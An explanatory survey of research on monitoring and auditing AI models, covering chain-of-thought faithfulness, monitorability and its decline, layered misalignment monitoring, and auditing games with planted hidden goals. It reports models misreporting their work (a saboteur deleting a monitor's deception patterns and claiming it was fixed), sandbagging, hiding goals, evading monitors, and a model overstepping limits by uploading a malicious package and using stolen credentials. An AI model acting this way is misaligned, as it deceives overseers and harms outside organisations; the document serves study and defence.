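Only the last of these problems is simple to fix, by paying for more reading. Reasoning can also be useful when it is read later. After the July attack, OpenAI searched the stored reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the main model involved. In rare cases, agents had also learned to leave notes for one another in shared systems, and training had rewarded them for doing so. The METR inquiry had not been able to examine that part of the explanation.

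### The hint tests of 2025

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models mention the real causes of their answers. They gave two models exam questions with a clue to the answer. If a model changed its answer to match the clue, the clue had presumably caused the change, and an accurate chain of thought should have included it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to a review of the research in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

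In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the clues. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the clues.

The 25% and 39% mainly measure how often the models mentioned clues, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question without much written reasoning. The test did not show that a model could hide a plan that it had to work out in writing. A clue can also shape the written steps without being named, as Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in a paper published in July 2026, which Exame also describes. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the clue test passed other measures of faithfulness. These objections apply less to the second experiment, because the models there argued for wrong answers.

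"Faithful" reasoning, in this research, is text that reflects the computation the model actually performed. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways for it to be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

| What is wrong with the text | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards | Plant a clue and check whether the text mentions it |
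| Producing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the text and check whether the answer suffers |
| The exact wording carries a hidden code | Reword the text without changing its meaning and check whether performance drops |

No leading developer publishes results for all three. Anthropic's audits regularly find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in the company's more powerful models. By contrast, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, though it has seen no evidence of hidden codes in Astra's reasoning.

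### Measuring what a monitor can work out

For oversight, the chain of thought only has to let a reader work out the fact that matters, such as whether the model cheated. It does not have to describe everything the model computed. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

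Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, measure this directly. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain of thought and tries to infer something about the first model's behaviour. They use three types of test, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a later study that reused six of the tests, gives examples:

| Type of test | What the monitor must work out | Example |
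|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether something the researchers added affected the answer | An instruction that gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose |
| Process | How the model reached its answer | Which theorems it used |
| Outcome property | Whether the answer has a particular fault | Whether the model claims to have finished a task when it lacked necessary information |

Their score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases. In April 2026, the team published most of the test data, along with code for computing the score, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

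In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Nine months later, the company reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did.

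In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. But the lower count is harder to interpret because Astra also leaves less evidence. The company's other monitoring findings came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does.

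Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking security rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reports. A plausible explanation in the text may have convinced the monitor that the action was acceptable, much as GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agents it read about in the METR inquiry. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records it used. The two models also belong to the same family and may share blind spots, so a monitor from another company might have done better.

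When monitorability declines, text that shows no sign of a hidden goal becomes weaker evidence that the agent doesn't have one. Suppose 5% of agents have a hidden goal, and half of those would reveal it in writing. If an agent's text shows no sign of one, the chance that the agent has a hidden goal falls from 5% to 2.6%. If only a tenth would reveal it, the chance falls to 4.5%. A written confession is useful evidence in either case, provided the text is faithful.

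### How much models can do without writing

AISI has tracked the difficulty of the maths problems that models can solve without written working, measured by how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested before it, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's 2 December study.

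*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated the time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of them. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

The range of plans that a model could form without writing anything down has clearly grown. Planning a break-in for forty minutes is different from doing competition maths for the same time, though, and an agent that works for days probably still has to write a good deal. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

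OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measures monitorability indirectly, through how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. The first finding is discouraging because better prediction is one of developers' main goals. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

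Astra's architecture may be one of those changes. Press reports say it uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing a token, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. Looping would give the model more steps of reasoning between one written word and the next, which would weaken the argument from working memory. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all.

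### How well models control what they write

A model that can control its written reasoning could, in principle, leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Researchers measure this control by giving models harmless instructions, such as to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought.

Results from early 2026 were reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study of more than 13 models, most of which followed instructions to control their reasoning less than 10% of the time. Told to avoid the term "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. OpenAI took this as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from monitors.

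By September, that argument no longer worked for the company's newest model. Financial Express reports that, on chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Other companies saw smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in a previous model, and Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for the length of the reasoning.

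The effect of training on this ability is unclear. The early study found that one common form of reinforcement learning reduced control more than tenfold. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can both increase it. The type of training probably matters, so developers can't assume that more training will keep the reasoning honest.

Control is also a weak guide to how a model will behave. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the link between control and monitorability changed with the instruction and the test. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. Control gets harder as the text gets longer. AISI found that even recent models struggled to keep omitting something over tens of thousands of words, which is encouraging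 for investigations of long tasks like the Hugging Face attack. But when AISI asked models to evade monitors in simulations, recent models succeeded more often overall than earlier ones.

### How developers try to keep reasoning readable

The main precaution is to avoid basing training rewards on the chain of thought, including on scores of its readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an automated rating of how easily a person can follow the text and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains, but advises developers not to train on the rating. A model trained on it might learn to produce text that scores well but explains little.

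Korbak and colleagues do not call for an absolute ban on grading the reasoning, because grading it might sometimes make models much safer while reducing monitorability only slightly. They want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, such as whether to go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. They make no recommendation on showing the full reasoning to users. Users might spot problems, but the company would then be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that looks respectable.

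Companies also have to read what they preserve. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes the system the company uses now. Details in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* show how the layers work:

1. A cheap check of the model's activations flags anything that might be worrying. OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that this check clears. Its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal coding work skip this layer, so everything from them goes to the next one.
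2. A model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, looking for deception or unauthorised behaviour. For those advanced runs and internal coding work, it does this at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards gaps of no more than 30 minutes.
3. If the reader flags something, an investigating agent examines the wider record and can run code to check the evidence.
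4. Further automated investigation follows, and people respond to serious cases.

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That is a lot of money at OpenAI's scale, but it is a reasonable expense if it prevents another attack like July's. The expense will become harder to justify if the chain of thought contains less and less of the model's reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with actions alone.

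Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Davies and Bearman propose five disclosures, covering access to the raw reasoning, its readability, its faithfulness, how often monitors miss harmful behaviour and how much the reasoning helps them. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had together reported on all five, but no single company had. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare. Under the EU's code of practice, companies file their reports on monitorability with the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

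OpenAI released Astra despite the disclosure. The company says that keeping its models' reasoning monitorable is a core research goal, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 position paper. But Инк notes that a smaller model with a long chain of thought, which is easier to monitor, can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, though it needs more computing power to do the same work. A company that chose the smaller model would risk losing customers to a competitor whose model is faster but has less readable reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

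## Audits of models with deliberately planted hidden goals

Investigators who infer an agent's motives from its chain of thought usually can't check whether they are right, because nobody knows the true answer. Investigators in the METR inquiry had this problem when they concluded that the Hugging Face agents' main motive was to learn about the scorer. Researchers can avoid it by having one team train a model to have a hidden goal and a second team try to find the goal without being told what it is. The first team then checks the second team's answer.

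Researchers call this exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists breed for experiments. The games matter because AI companies audit new models before release and cite the results as evidence that the models are safe.

### A model trained to please its grader

The best-known auditing game, from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025), is based on a weakness in how chatbots learn. During training, a second AI called a reward model scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human judgement. Reward models make mistakes, so a chatbot could learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

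Marks and colleagues invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model readily disclosed that it was aiming for high scores, so they also trained it never to give that reason, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

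The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 scoring mistakes and held back five others to test whether it had learned a goal or just 47 separate habits. The model also exploited held-back mistakes, which it had read about but never practised exploiting. All these behaviours had in common was the model's belief that they earned high scores, so the best explanation is that its goal was to score highly.

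### How three of the four teams found the goal

Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. They knew only that something was wrong with the model. After a period of open investigation, Marks and colleagues told each team about one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. Three teams answered correctly. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

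Auditors who chatted with the model found many oddities but no reason for them. When they asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it gave a vague answer about depth of flavour, though it rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Auditors learned more by writing the opening words of a private note and letting the model continue, because the continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models. The model also revealed more when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, since its training in secrecy had covered only the assistant's side.

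The decisive step was finding the small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. Teams could then read the list or ask the model for all the information it had on the subject. The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked at which features became active, and found one that also responded to the documents about reward models.

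Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence turned up the documents just as well as the sparse autoencoder, which had at first seemed to extract a secret from the model. But searching the data with a chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, whereas the autoencoder revealed that features about reward-model mistakes were active while the model was writing the recipe. The researchers turned those features on and off and established that the features caused the model to add chocolate, which is better evidence of a motive than anything the model said about itself.

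Four teams are too few to support strong conclusions, as Anthropic acknowledges. The training data was also unusually helpful to auditors because it included documents explaining the hidden goal. A goal that develops from millions of ordinary examples won't come with such documents.

### AuditBench's 56 models

Auditing games with human auditors are slow, and the same people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* and used an AI agent to investigate them.

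All 56 AuditBench models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but positive feedback. A few, such as becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. AuditBench therefore tests how well an investigator finds hidden behaviour, which is not always the same as finding a motive.

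The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** The model trained on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in tests designed to extract a confession, the document-trained models confessed about 51% of the time and the demonstration-trained ones about 9%. To make the models more secretive, the researchers collected confessions, had another model remove the admissions, and trained on the edited versions. A stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write, and reduced the confession rates to about 2% and 1% respectively. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and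 two levels of secrecy training gives 56 models.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

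Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who reported ten suspicions about a real model might be wrong about nine of them, and somebody would have to check them all. Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the success rates do not measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that has none.

### Which tools helped the investigator

The investigator could always chat with the model and set its instructions. With only these abilities, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most useful additions were three ways of getting unusual text out of the model. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's message. In text completion, the investigator removes the chat format, so the model continues a piece of text.

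These methods added no benefit when the investigator had to use them by hand, but they helped a great deal when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
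| Any of those three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked well on the models that favoured Anthropic researchers. The investigator rarely discovered this behaviour through chat because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the models had to write users' messages, they wrote as users who said they worked there. The investigator then made the same claim and saw the difference in treatment. With a helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another.

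Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. The three that read them were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and the logit lens, which converts a half-finished computation into the words it seems to be heading towards. The other two used steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

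Sparse autoencoders did sometimes help. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to the subject of regulation. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with either prefilling or text completion and a helper, neither of which requires access to activations.

### Why some models were much harder to audit

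Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, compared with 22.2% of runs on demonstration-trained models with KTO training.

A document-trained model was trained on descriptions of its own behaviour, so an investigator may be able to get it to repeat them. Text completion works especially well because it resembles the model's training, and with a helper it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models. When a model was trained on demonstrations of the behaviour instead, the investigator usually has to observe the behaviour itself, which is difficult if it appears only when someone discusses Russia. KTO training then removes most of the remaining confessions. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

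A goal that a model picks up from rewards is probably more like one trained in through demonstrations, since nobody will have written thousands of documents describing it. If so, the best tool's 58.0% success rate is too optimistic for audits of real models, because it depends heavily on results from models trained on documents about themselves.

### Evidence that the investigator failed to use

A tool can turn up good evidence without helping the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They identified three causes.

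In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. It also used prefilling poorly, starting the model's answers with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

In other runs, a tool misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those faults. Petri's records concentrated on dramatic scenarios such as sabotage. When the investigator had these records, it asked the model far fewer questions of its own and often used those questions to test ideas from the records. It identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

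The investigator also misread good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour.

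A stronger investigator would probably narrow this gap, and today's models are much better than Claude Haiku 4.5. It would help less with the models that were hardest to audit, where the tools often produced little evidence.

### Access to weights and training data

The 2025 game is weak evidence that auditors need the training data, since only one team lacked the data and the teams' access to the model also varied. In AuditBench, the best tools needed neither the training data nor the model's weights, which are the parameters that training adjusts.

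A third game supports giving auditors wider access. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025) announced a test of ten ways to detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The full study, Sheshadri and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), found that auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone. These results are consistent if access matters most when the hidden behaviour looks innocent from outside. A deliberately wrong answer is harder to recognise than flattery because it looks just like an honest mistake.

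Even the methods that don't need the model's weights require more than an ordinary chat account, because many commercial services do not let customers remove the chat format or write the model's side of the conversation. The furniture shop could not have audited its invoice agent this way, though the developer could have. Anyone can examine the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data is often secret. The METR inquiry had neither the training data nor the main model, so it could not have used most of these methods. Even access to the data doesn't guarantee that an audit will succeed, because harmful training data can pass safety screening.

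### Catching an overt saboteur

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two harmless models for comparison, so unlike AuditBench, this test could reveal false alarms.

To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage its work and recorded what it did. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private planning from the records, and trained the saboteurs on what was left. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents in which Claude turned against Anthropic after seeing the company behave unethically. The saboteurs were "overt" because they had not been trained to evade an audit.

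Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from roughly 700 scenarios. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the probability that a model would try to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. One piece of evidence was a conversation in which a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the patterns the monitor used to recognise deception, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

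Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but there were thousands of other conversations, and even the harmless models misbehaved in some of them, so the sabotage didn't stand out. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the worst scores. As in AuditBench, the automated system had the evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

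The test was easier than a real audit in one important way, because Bowman knew that the task was to separate saboteurs from harmless models. But the harmless models also made it harder, because they were experimental versions that misbehaved more than the models Anthropic sells. Petri's scores alone would have been enough to distinguish all three saboteurs from a normal Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Treutlein and colleagues expect a model to be much harder to catch if its sabotage looks like honest mistakes, or if it recognises an audit and behaves well until it is over. Their result therefore supports only the claim that Anthropic's audit would probably notice a model that made no effort to hide.

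### What Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5 missed

Later in 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises' instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" about misalignment this severe.

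The audit missed a tendency to attack real companies because Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The tendency does not seem to reflect a hidden goal, because Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. But an audit could miss a hidden goal in the same way if the goal appears only in unusual circumstances.

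The model's stated reason for its actions was doubtful, too. It repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated, and in July Anthropic had largely accepted this explanation. Researchers then edited the evidence the model saw and restarted it from points in the middle of the incident. When they made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not behave very differently. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

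Anthropic has since added tests for these situations. In a re-creation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right about the re-creation, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real target.

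### Whether planted goals are realistic

The main objection to all these games is that a planted goal may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in training. Redwood Research argues that it is unclear how far auditors' successes in games carry over to reality, and notes that auditors failed to identify the planted model in one recent game.

Planted goals may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through brief training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internal activity. A goal that built up over months of varied training might be spread much more thinly. The model that has it might also be more capable than Llama 3.3 and able to work out for itself when to hide it.

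Planted goals may also be harder to find than goals acquired by accident. Researchers train their models to resist questioning, but a model that acquired a goal by accident might reveal it when asked. Planting a goal can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined two published sets of models with planted goals and found that many had become worse at conversation or wrote less natural reasoning. In one set, a model trained to answer only yes or no could no longer explain its decisions, which made it harder to audit. In the other, the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed closer to the original. A tool could therefore do badly in an auditing game because the model is damaged, and do better on an undamaged model.

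Researchers reply that they can't measure an auditor's success without knowing the right answer. Anthropic compares auditing games to contests where security experts practise breaking into computers. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which kind of model with a planted goal best resembles a future one, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds. Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest training methods that do less damage, including blending the altered model's weights with the original's.

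This reply justifies using the games to compare tools and to expose weak ones, such as the average scores that failed to reveal two saboteurs. But it does not show that a tool's success rate in a game is its chance of finding a real hidden goal. To estimate that chance, researchers would need to test their tools on behaviour that nobody planted, which some have started to do.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of its parameters change. The method relies on the idea that a model relearns a behaviour it already has faster than it learns a new one. It distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from.

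The method also worked on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though nobody is known to have trained it to. When retraining could change only 5% of its parameters, the model learned to make such false claims at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could change. It did not measurably learn to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in it. However, the auditor must be able to retrain the model and must already suspect the behaviour. Kane and colleagues also have not established how often the method gives a wrong answer.

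Tools that read activations have done less well on natural behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to see what changed them. Agents with activation-reading tools predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. AuditBench's results for such tools were also disappointing, and this agreement suggests that planting the goals was probably not the only reason.

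Researchers can also choose the training conditions and let a goal develop from them. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models tested did so. Nobody had trained it to attack Hugging Face, so it is closer to a natural case than a model trained on 40,000 documents about itself. But the researchers are also less certain what its goal is, and therefore whether an auditor has found it.

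## Translating a model's internal activity into words

Activations can contain information that a model never writes down, which makes them attractive evidence about its motives now that some models need less written reasoning. But an activation is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the method on a planted goal and on models' suspicion that they are being tested.

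### From numbers to text and back

The method uses three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target, stays unchanged, and the other two learn to translate its activations:

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer.
2. The second copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
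3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

In symbols, let h be the activation, z the description and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor makes from it. Training tries to minimise

L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ]

The part inside the brackets is the error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. E averages this error over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write for each. If h were just (0.6, 0.8) and R(z) were (0.5, 0.9), the error would be 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

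The reconstructor can learn by comparing its output with the original activation. The verbaliser has no correct descriptions to copy, so it learns by trial and error, and training favours the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

The researchers score reconstructions as 1 − L/L₀, where L is the reconstruction error and L₀ is the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the average guess scores 0. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

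In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ends with a man grabbing a carrot. The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrot to cheese in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model was using to plan its line.

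### Why accurate rebuilding does not make a description true

The formula doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, "banana" stands for deception. In some early experiments, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose.

The researchers now start by training both models on readable summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. To check whether the finished descriptions carried information in a hidden code, they reworded them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the summaries were Opus 4.5's guesses at what a model would be thinking about while reading a text, and those guesses may have biased what the verbaliser learned to write.

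False claims can also help reconstruction. When the target read about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned, but the mistake still pointed the reconstructor towards roughly the right subject. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims about a related subject hurt it more than removing irrelevant ones. The results were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

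A description can also score well while omitting something important. Suppose a hidden goal accounts for 1% of the variation in an activation. A description that omits the goal could still score 0.8, and training would barely reward the verbaliser for mentioning it.

### The hidden-motivation test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit mistakes in reward models and to conceal why it did so. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the published auditing game. The agent could question the Haiku model and, in some runs, use the method's autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data.

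The auditor succeeded only if its report established that the target had learned about reward-model mistakes as a documented phenomenon and that this explained its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The auditor could do this by naming the invented Oxford study from the target's training data, or by finding internal evidence that the target associated its habits with such mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two of the researchers had adjusted its instructions until its verdicts matched theirs on 22 examples.

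According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an auditor with the autoencoder but no training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded in under 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical successful run, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the answer and found descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases".

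This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, repeating the audit ten times would give about a 75% chance of at least one correct report. With a real model, though, the auditor would have to pick out a correct report from the others without knowing the right answer.

The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found features related to reward-model mistakes just before the middle of the network. When they trained an autoencoder on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned the target's particular habits but not reward models. Someone looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose and might have to train and run several autoencoders.

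The target had also learned about reward-model mistakes from documents, which probably made the test easier, as it did in AuditBench. The verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it had some of the same knowledge in its weights, although the autoencoder's training text did not include the invented study.

The autoencoder's usefulness depended on which training data the auditor could search. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented study, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. When it could search all the data, it tended to look in the later stages, where the study was missing, and the autoencoder improved its success rate. The autoencoder therefore seems most useful when investigators have no training data or don't know which part to search.

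### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested can make developers too confident about how it will behave elsewhere. Asking it afterwards whether it suspected a test is unreliable, because it might lie and the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and generated a description for each token. They flagged the whole transcript if another model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

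| Setting | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|
| Test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability | 26% |
| Real use of Claude's website by people who had agreed to share their data | Under 1% |
| Coding work inside Anthropic | 4% (2 of 50) |

In the destructive-actions test, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. Both flagged transcripts from Anthropic's internal work were conversations about designing tests, so the flags were probably false alarms.

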